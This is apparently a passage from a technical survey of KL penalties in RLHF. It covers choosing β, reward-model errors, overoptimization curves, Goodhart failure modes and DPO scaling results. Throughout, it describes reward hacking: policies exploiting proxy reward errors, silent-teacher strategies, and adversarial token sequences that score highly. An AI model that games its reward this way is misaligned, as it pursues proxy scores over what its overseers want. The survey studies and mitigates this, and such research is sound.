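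Fresh errors, which are redrawn each time a response is scored, don't change the optimum if their mean is zero, because the objective depends on each response's average reward. They do make each gradient step less accurate, so training needs more samples or a smaller learning rate. Frozen errors stay the same every time a response is scored, so the policy learns to produce the responses that the proxy overrates.

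The same distinction applies to Russo and Zou's result. If the choice of result is independent of the noise, both I and the bias are zero. This happens when an analyst chooses a result using one half of the data and estimates it using the other. If each result is an average over n independent data points, the bound on the bias shrinks by a factor of √n.

Suppose a judge model's scores have a true variance of 1, a frozen error variance of 1 and a fresh error variance of 3. The best β depends on how the trainer uses the judge:

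- If the judge scores every response anew during training, the fresh error averages out and the effective reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so β* is 2c.
- If the trainer scores a fixed set of responses once and trains on the stored scores, all the error is frozen. The reliability is 1/(1 + 1 + 3) = 0.2 and β* is 5c.
- If the trainer stores the average of four scores instead, the fresh part falls to 0.75 and β* is 2.75c.

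Scoring the same responses twice detects only the fresh error. A judge that gives a response the same score every time looks perfectly reliable on this test, even if it consistently overrates confident writing. Detecting frozen error requires comparing the judge's scores with the true reward, or at least with the scores of a judge that makes different mistakes.

The distinction between fresh and frozen errors is less sharp in language models. Long responses almost never repeat, so training averages scores across similar responses instead of many scores of the same one. A short run may therefore leave some of the fresh error in the policy's parameters. Fresh errors in a batch also behave like frozen ones while PPO makes repeated passes over it.

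Averaging several reward models reduces the frozen error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the average of n reward models earns close to the true reward of a policy trained on the true reward itself, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel on average, and they leave shared biases to future work. Such biases are likely, since developers often train the models on the same preference data. If the frozen error variance is 1 and the models share half of it, averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.6 and β* from 2c to 1.6c, but adding more models cannot bring β* below 1.5c.

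### Finding where true reward peaks

When reward errors depend on response quality, true reward can rise and then fall even if drift does no harm. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where this overoptimization begins the hacking threshold. They study methods that leave the model unchanged and select among its responses, such as best-of-n. In best-of-n, the threshold is a number of samples.

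For example, suppose we rank the reference's responses to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be a response's position from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Suppose also that its true reward is u − u²⁰. True reward then rises with the proxy score up to about the 85th percentile and falls to zero at the very top, where the proxy's worst errors are. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, has an average true reward of 19n / ((n + 1)(n + 20)). This is 0.45 for one sample, peaks at 0.63 for four or five, and falls to 0.50 for 16 and 0.22 for 64. The threshold is therefore four or five samples, or a KL divergence of about 0.6 to 0.8 nats from the reference.

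A similar condition applies to the tilted policy. As 1/β rises, the true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward among the policy's own responses. The threshold is where this covariance reaches zero and a higher proxy score no longer goes with a better response. In the normal model the covariance is always σ², so it has no threshold.

Including the cost of drift gives a more general version of β*, which is also a new derivation. As 1/β rises, the KL divergence grows at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward divided by β. The gain and the cost balance when

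```
β = c / slope
```

where the slope is the expected rise in true reward for each extra unit of proxy reward, measured on the policy's own responses. In the normal model the slope is the reliability. Outside it, the slope usually changes as the policy drifts, so a trainer can measure it again during the run and raise β as it falls. If it reaches zero, no finite β justifies being that far from the reference.

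Khalaf and colleagues turn the threshold condition into an algorithm, HedgeTune. It takes responses with both a proxy and a true score, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. The true scores can come from people or from a judge too expensive to use in training, and the trainer needs them only once.

They also state a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point, so a search can't stop at the wrong one. The theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too general. Let the proxy score x be normal with a mean that rises as optimization gets stronger, and let the true reward be 1 + sin x. This satisfies the theorem's conditions, yet the average true reward rises and falls indefinitely. The claim holds if true reward, plotted against proxy score, rises and falls only once. A trainer who isn't sure of that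 should plot the estimated true reward over the whole range of settings.

The number of true scores needed depends on where the threshold is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that true reward at any β can be predicted from the reference's responses alone, by weighting each response in proportion to exp(p/β) and comparing the weighted average of the true scores with the plain average. In their tests the estimate usually settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, but it needed more when β was small, because a few high-scoring responses then carry nearly all the weight. In the normal model, at a KL divergence of K nats, weighting reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 responses to about 1,000 × exp(−2K), which is 135 at 1 nat, 18 at 2 nats and less than one at 4.

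A few hundred true scores on the reference's responses can therefore locate a threshold that lies within about a nat of the reference. To find one further away, the trainer has to collect true scores on responses from the partly trained policy. With a hundred of these scores, the trainer can estimate the correlation between proxy and true reward to within about 0.1, which is enough to see that a strong correlation has disappeared but not to find exactly where it crossed zero.

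In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model scored 12,600 responses to each prompt, far more than people could. They trained small proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong. Tuning the number of samples or the softness of the selection reached the highest gold reward in cases where hacking appeared. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best setting was to use the reference unchanged.

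### Regret bounds and the choice of β

Other theoretical work studies how fast a learner can approach the penalized optimum, measured by regret, the total shortfall over time compared with a learner that knew the best policy from the start. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that picks one of N options in each of T rounds and sees a reward between 0 and 1 plus a fresh error. When β is above roughly √(N/T), regret grows in proportion to N/β and only with the square of log T. Below that, it grows like √(N·T), about as fast as without a penalty. With 100 options and a million rounds, the boundary is near 0.01.

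These results show that a stronger anchor makes the problem easier to learn, but they can't be used to choose β, because regret is measured against the optimum for that β. With a very large β the optimum is the reference, so the learner has almost no regret even though it learns almost nothing. Ji and colleagues point out that low regret on the penalized objective doesn't guarantee low regret in plain reward. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) has the same limitation, because its optimum also depends on β. It shows that a penalized learner working from a fixed dataset needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, instead of the usual 1/ε², to come within ε of that optimum.

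The regret bound gives a rough estimate of the best β for a trainer who cares only about plain reward. The tilted policy's average reward is below the best option's by at most β · log(1/q), where q is the reference's probability of choosing the best option. Over T rounds that gap adds up to at most T · β · log(1/q), and learning adds about N/β of regret. Ignoring logarithms, the total is smallest when β is near √(N/T), the boundary between Ji and colleagues' two cases. So when the noise is fresh and drift does no harm, the best β shrinks toward zero as data accumulates. The formula c/reliability gives the same limit, because c is zero when drift does no harm.

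A small β can also greatly increase the number of samples needed for training. For a given β, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an algorithm approaching the penalized optimum must sample a number of responses from the model at least on the order of the smaller of two quantities. One is exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward. With R = 1, this is about 7 at β = 0.5, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The other is the coverage, the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any response's probability above the reference's. If the reference already writes the best responses one time in 50, the coverage is at most 50 however small β gets. Lowering β therefore requires many more samples mainly when good responses are rare under the reference.

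## When, in theory, a KL penalty fails

The formula β* = c/reliability assumes that reward errors are normally distributed, that each prompt gets a single response, and that the reference model's behaviour is acceptable. For each assumption, researchers have built cases that violate it. In these cases, a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference gains no true reward or does much worse than the reference. Whether a larger β would help depends on which assumption fails.

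### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference. If the true reward has a light tail, these policies gain almost no true reward. When the proxy's errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty keeps raising true reward, as in the normal model.

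The construction moves a little probability onto the responses with the largest errors:

1. Choose a threshold t, and let q be the reference's probability of writing a response whose error exceeds t.
2. Raise the total probability of those responses from q to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down all the others to compensate.
3. The proxy reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the responses now has errors above t.
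4. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log((c/t)/q). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, and the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Errors above a threshold t then average 1.5t. If the policy produces such errors with probability c/t, and c = 10, the proxy reward rises by about 15 whatever the value of t.

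| Threshold t | Reference's share above t | Policy's share above t | KL (nats) | Most true gain possible at this KL | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 100 million |

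If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same shift at t = 100 would cost about 500 nats.

A larger β doesn't solve the problem. Even at β = 1,000, the policy in the last row gains 15 units and loses only 0.29 to the penalty. In the formula for the tilted policy, Z(x) is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum. A KL budget doesn't solve it either. Kwa and colleagues expect a policy held at a fixed KL to end up with almost no true gain, because making rare exploits more extreme raises the proxy reward more per unit of KL than improving ordinary responses does.

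A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't strictly have a heavy tail. The practical question is whether they behave as if they did over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also tested Starling on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked close to normally distributed, except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

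Kwa and colleagues then used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so unlikely under Llama that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and the policy would gain less than 0.03 in reward. This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the whole reward rather than the tail of its error.

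The proof also shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. The reference model produces a response in the first row's extreme range once in a million samples, so a run of two million episodes, like that of Ziegler and colleagues, would sample about two, and almost certainly none from the second row. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post presenting the result, added that any response rare enough to add little KL but rewarding enough to change the policy would stand out in the training logs. The post's author agreed, but remained concerned about future systems that might work out which responses earn high reward without first sampling them.

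Training can also create heavy tails that were absent at the start. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studied runs in which token-level attacks on the reward model produced extreme scores. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising with divergence while the gold reward rose and then fell. With a penalty on the Rényi divergence, which weights large probability ratios more heavily, the gold reward usually rose and then levelled off. Both penalties used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the difference may come from the Rényi penalty holding the policy closer to the reference model.

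The last column of the table, the χ² divergence, shows why a different divergence can help. The χ² divergence is the policy's average probability ratio to the reference, minus 1. It rises from row to row while the KL divergence falls, because it is sensitive to how many times more likely the extreme responses have become. For any reward with a finite standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ√χ², however heavy the tail. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of 1 + χ², so it grows much more slowly. At β = 1, a policy that wrote only responses with errors above 100 would gain about 148 units and incur a Rényi penalty of 13.8. The Rényi penalty removes the exploits that incur almost no KL penalty, but it can't limit the gain from an unbounded reward.

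Bounding the reward is the simplest fix. If every response scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation in the bound σ√(2K) is at most 0.5, so a policy 0.02 nats from the reference can gain at most 0.1. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) bounds the reward by using the estimated probability that a person would prefer the response to a comparison response, and attributes the method's stability to this limit on the reward. Bounding has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if the trainer clipped its profits. Citation counts present the same problem.

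### Errors that depend on the true reward

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the overoptimization Gao and colleagues observed comes from errors that depend on the true reward, and they give an example in which light-tailed errors don't prevent it. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say the true reward tends to 0 under strong optimization. The limit is actually 1, because responses near the top of the mediocre range come to dominate, but the true reward still can't rise beyond that.

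Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more systematically. Suppose the true reward has variance σ², the error has variance τ², and the two are jointly normal with covariance κ. The slope of true reward on proxy reward, which determined the best β in the normal model, is then

```
slope = (σ² + κ) / (σ² + τ² + 2κ)
```

If σ² is larger than τ², the slope is positive and true reward keeps rising with the proxy. With a noisier proxy, the slope can be negative. For σ² = 1, τ² = 4 and κ = −1.5, it is −0.25, so true reward falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit the proxy gains. A trainer can detect this before training, because the proxy and the true reward are already negatively correlated on the reference model's responses.

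Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that, in the normally distributed case, the correlation between proxy and true reward among responses above a cutoff shrinks to zero as the cutoff rises, even though the true reward of those responses keeps improving. So a weak correlation among only the top-scoring responses is not evidence of overoptimization.

Heavy-tailed errors are more harmful when they depend on the true reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which large errors go with low true reward. In one version, the true reward has a minimum of 0 and averages 1 at the start, but it averages about 0.0025 among responses with proxy scores above 20.

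When light-tailed errors are worst at high scores, a larger β helps because it stops the policy before it reaches those scores. Bounding the reward doesn't help, since a bounded score can still be wrong at the top of its range. Another option is to correct the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests a reward model fine-tuned to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. With an ordinary proxy reward, a KL penalty produced a much better policy than no penalty. With the pessimistic reward, a policy trained without the penalty moved far from the reference and still performed well against human responses. In that experiment, moving far from the reference hurt the policy only when the reward model overestimated responses.

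### Small changes that add up over many steps

When a model takes many steps in a conversation or uses tools, each action changes what it sees next. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a KL penalty on the choice of action at each step can miss large changes in the states the policy reaches. In their example, a policy controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

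Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps the reference model makes an irreversible mistake with probability 0.0001, and the trained policy makes it with probability 0.001. The KL divergence is only 0.0014 nats per step, but the chance of making the mistake by the end rises from 10% to 63%.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions is guaranteed to prevent this. For any such penalty, there is an environment where the penalized objective rises while true reward falls. But the KL divergence summed over all steps, about 0.89 nats in this example, does limit how far the distribution of situations can move. A trainer who penalizes a per-step average can get the same protection from a larger β, but the β needed grows with the number of steps.

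Their alternative is to penalize the difference between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it reaches and actions it takes there. If the proxy and true reward have a correlation of r over the reference's situations and actions, they prove that

```
true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]
```

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. The result requires finite variances but no assumption about tails or independence. It suggests subtracting √χ² from the proxy reward with a coefficient of σ_proxy · √(1 − r²), which is 0.44 proxy standard deviations at r = 0.9, 0.87 at r = 0.5 and almost 1 at r = 0.1.

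The guarantee is conservative. In the normal model with a reliability of 0.5, the guaranteed true gain at a KL of 0.25 nats is 0.19 standard deviations, while the actual gain is 0.5. By 1 nat the guaranteed gain is zero, although the actual gain is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some environments no policy can raise the right-hand side above zero, even when better policies exist. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

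Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments, choosing the best coefficient for each by true reward, which a trainer without access to the true reward couldn't do. On the insulin task, in thousands of reward units, the reference scored −72.6 and a policy trained without a penalty scored −599. The KL penalty on actions prevented this collapse but scored −73.4, no better than the reference. Penalties on occupancy scored −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with χ², close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from penalizing occupancy rather than actions, and the type of divergence mattered little.

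Occupancy penalties are harder to apply because they require training a separate network to estimate how the two occupancy measures differ. When a model writes one response to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, since the response is a single action. The language model experiment was of this kind. The policy trained with the χ² penalty scored 16.94, the one trained with the KL penalty scored 16.81, and the reference scored 16.37. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

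### A reference model that rules out too little

The reference model is often trained to imitate something the trainer trusts, such as human writing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the reference model without being close to what that model imitates. Suppose the people being imitated would never take some action, but the reference model, having seen limited data, gives that action a probability of 1%. A policy identical to the reference model has zero KL from it but infinite KL from the people.

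The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In an unprecedented situation, it still gives some weight to the possibility that the people it imitates will start doing something new, such as pursuing the reward as hard as they can, which takes only a short program to describe. If that description takes 30 more bits, the imitator gives it a weight of at least about 2⁻³⁰, so a policy that behaves this way incurs a total KL penalty of at most about 21 nats, however long the episode lasts. More data about the people barely helps, because simple unprecedented situations keep arising.

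Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference and a simulated student. The policy played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the policy learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, while the policy established the silence, and staying silent afterward added almost none. A judge model rated the reference's conversations better than this policy's 89% of the time, compared with 85% when the budget was 10 nats.

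A response pattern that adds 10 nats of KL divergence can be one the reference would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers would behave this way even less often, which suggests that the policy was further from real conversations than from Mixtral. However, the theorem is about an imitator that nobody can compute, and the experiment didn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple. Sentiment is also a poor measure of teaching, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four runs with the smaller budget because it had learned too little.

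The reward in this experiment was bounded, so bounding the reward does not prevent this failure. A larger β can help, but the necessary value depends on the length of the episode, because the policy incurs the KL once while the extra reward keeps accumulating. If silence earns 0.1 more per reply and takes 20 nats of KL to establish, β must exceed 0.25 to discourage it over 50 replies and 2.5 over 500. When Cohen and colleagues tried a fixed penalty per token, it either had no effect once the policy found a high-reward strategy or stopped the policy from learning. They therefore built a hard limit on total KL into the model. They recommend judging drift by total KL, since longer conversations with the same KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies.

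Replacing KL with another divergence can make things worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, makes only reward-maximizing actions more likely, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. They didn't test χ², which would penalize the switch far more heavily than KL does. A policy that always followed a pattern with probability e⁻²⁰ under the reference would have a KL of 20 nats and a χ² of about 485 million.

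Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the trusted people's behaviour that remains plausible. If the true explanation is among them, the KL from this imitator is at least as large as the KL from the people, so the penalty is strict enough. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator for a language model, and are reluctant to rely on an ensemble of models where mistakes could be catastrophic.

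## Measured curves of reward against KL distance

As a policy drifts from its reference model, its true reward can in theory keep rising, level off, or rise and then fall, depending on the errors in the proxy reward. Researchers test this by training policies on a proxy reward to different KL distances and scoring the responses with something closer to the true reward. Early studies used human raters. Later ones used a large reward model or a strong language model instead, which made it practical to collect enough measurements to fit formulas to the curves.

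### Curves from human raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They optimized several policies against the same reward model, using a different KL coefficient for each, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the original posters' own.

With a strong penalty, the policies improved on the starting model. As the penalty weakened, the labelers' preference for the summaries first lagged the reward model's predictions, then declined. In the most heavily optimized policies, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices. Stiennon and colleagues publish samples from one of these policies at a KL of 250 from the reference. In nats, that is more than 5 per token for a 48-token summary, so a typical token was over a hundred times more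 probable under the policy than under the reference.

The same study also tested ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from the starting models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the trained policies, which is chance. The reward models still agreed with labelers on 62% of the pairs from trained policies. A trainer can run this test with 200 fresh comparisons, which give the agreement rate a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Once a reward model's agreement with labelers on the policy's own responses falls to chance, more optimization against it is unlikely to help.

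Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The reward model's score was nearly linear in the square root of the KL divergence, and the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel.

Their explanation is that the policy changes only a little. Call the size of the change t. The starting policy was not already optimized for this reward, so reward rises in proportion to t. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it rises in proportion to t²:

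```
reward gain ≈ g · t
KL          ≈ h · t² / 2
so reward gain ≈ g · √(2 · KL / h)
```

Here g and h are constants that depend on the model and the reward. Bai and colleagues conclude that most of training stays in this range of small changes. The straight line is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the normal model of a noisy reward gives the same line at any distance, with a proxy gain of exactly √(2K) times the proxy's standard deviation.

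The reward on their vertical axis was also the proxy reward. When crowdworkers compared snapshots from the training runs, their ratings did not match the reward model's predictions. A second test showed the same problem without crowdworkers rating the snapshots. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimized policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but then the held-out model's score fell behind. Larger reward models were more robust. This test can miss errors that both models share, so the true gap may be larger.

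"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1. On the paper's reward scale, a difference of 0.1 between two responses means the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. The paper notes that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Its curves therefore describe policies trained with almost no KL penalty.

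### Gold reward models in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It came from the project behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and they kept a tenth of the pairs for validation. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

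They optimized against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with PPO reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled them to a variance of 1. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty except in one set of runs.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward R:

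```
reinforcement learning:   R = d · (a − b · log d)
best-of-n:                R = d · (a − b · d)
```

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors overtake the gains.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying many, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. But after they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, it predicted the gold reward well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the reference model. Versions with a finite slope there either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

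They interpret a as the effect of independent noise. With such noise, the true gain in the normal model is σ · √(2 · reliability) · d. They attribute b mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

### Where the curves peak

Each formula has one peak, which is where the slope with respect to d is zero. For reinforcement learning:

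```
dR/dd = a − b · log d − b = 0
d* = exp(a/b − 1)
R* = b · d*
```

For best-of-n:

```
dR/dd = a − 2b · d = 0
d* = a / (2b)
R* = a² / (4b)
```

For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e ≈ 2.72, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 nats and the gold reward is 1.36 standard deviations. The bound σ√(2K) is 3.84 at that distance. Gold reward falls back to zero at 55 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than the reference. With the same constants, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1 nat, or about six samples, with a gold reward of 0.5, and falls back to zero at 4 nats.

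The location of the peak in the reinforcement learning formula is very sensitive to a/b, because that ratio is inside an exponential. If b is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 20, and at 0.3 it moves to 106. A trainer who has fitted a and b to a few noisy measurements will therefore not know the best KL distance precisely.

The error matters less than these numbers suggest, since the curve is flat near its peak. Substituting d* back into the formulas shows that the gold reward, as a share of its highest value, depends only on how far the policy is from the peak. If x = d/d*, the share is x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning and x(2 − x) for best-of-n:

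| KL as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Share of peak gold reward, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gold reward, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 10 | −48% | −368% |

Under reinforcement learning, stopping at a quarter of the best KL loses 15% of the possible gain, while going to four times the best KL loses 39%. At ten times the best KL, the policy is worse than the initial policy. Stopping early is therefore safer when the location of the peak is uncertain, which agrees with the normal model for cases where drift does harm. The reinforcement learning entries for small KL are less reliable because the formula behind them fails near the reference.

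### Reward model size, data and policy size

In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for proxy reward models of every size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore raises the peak and moves it further from the reference. In the best-of-n runs, both a and b changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's number of parameters.

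More preference data also gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but the trends in a and b were less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but four times as many distinct comparisons did. Weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. If that is right, a trainer could use validation loss to guess which of two reward models will tolerate a weaker KL penalty.

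Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold reward than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold reward, but the two peaked at almost the same KL distance. A trainer might therefore be able to find the KL distance at the peak with a small policy and reuse it for a large one, though the evidence covers only two policy sizes.

However, KL distances are not comparable between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it overoptimized at a larger KL distance. A KL budget that suits best-of-n could therefore stop a reinforcement learning run long before its peak. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the proxy or gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two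 methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### The effect of the penalty on the curve

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Policies at the same KL distance had about the same gold reward, whatever the coefficient. A larger coefficient made the KL divergence level off sooner, so the run settled at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL distance.

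At a given KL distance, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one. The penalty should have this effect, because the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL distance. But the gold reward was no higher, so the extra proxy reward came from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues therefore set the coefficient to 0 in all their other experiments.

If this holds generally, choosing β means choosing where to stop. The trainer has to find the peak either way, but the penalty keeps the policy near the chosen distance if nobody ends the run in time. The finding is less certain than the curves themselves, because Gao and colleagues had seen evidence that it might be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they mostly used the defaults. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the growth of KL even when β is 0, and they could not explain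 why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Later experiments have tested penalties and resets under other conditions. In at least one, Ackermann and colleagues got higher gold reward from resets, which suggests that the policy's route can matter as well as its distance from the reference model.

### Fresh labels during training

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of what new preference data is worth. Suppose a trainer divides a run into k rounds and, before each one, collects labels on the current policy's responses and retrains the reward model. Suppose also that each round covers the same distance d/k, and that a and b stay the same. Each round then adds (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), and the total is

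```
R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)
```

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, one round that ends at d = 2.72 gives a reward of 1.36, and four rounds that end at the same distance give 3.24. With k rounds, the best stopping point is at k times the distance, or k² times the KL divergence. Four rounds therefore move it from 7.4 nats to 118.

Gao and colleagues derived the formula for R but did not test it. It can't hold for a large k, because the formula for a single round fails at short distances. Also, a and b might get worse as the responses become harder to rank. Bai and colleagues have some evidence on that point. Their reward models picked the response people preferred in 74% of comparisons of responses from their base models and in 67% of those from policies already trained on human feedback. Even so, in an experiment with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred a policy whose reward model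 had learned partly from the newer comparisons.

All the curves from Gao and colleagues come from one setting, in which a "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment. The researchers saw visually similar results in a second environment, where a model answers questions with the help of web pages. But the gold and proxy models had the same architecture, and reward models tend to be correlated with each other, so a real proxy may differ from human judgment in ways that these proxies didn't differ from the gold model. The experiments also leave out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want. The policies were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the researchers warn that the curves may not hold for policies that are.

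### Direct preference optimization

Some training methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the tilted policy and solves it for the reward:

```
r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)
```

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO adjusts the policy until this implied reward predicts which of the two responses people preferred. Here β sets how much reward a given change in probability from the reference model implies, rather than weighting a measured KL divergence. With a larger β, the policy can fit the same preferences while moving less from the reference model.

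Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, under all three methods. In runs with a small β, the best model often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training lowered the win rate while the KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model and got worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was much more stable and barely overoptimized with IPO. This seems to conflict with the finding from Gao and colleagues that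 policy size hardly moves the peak. The likely reason is that under DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

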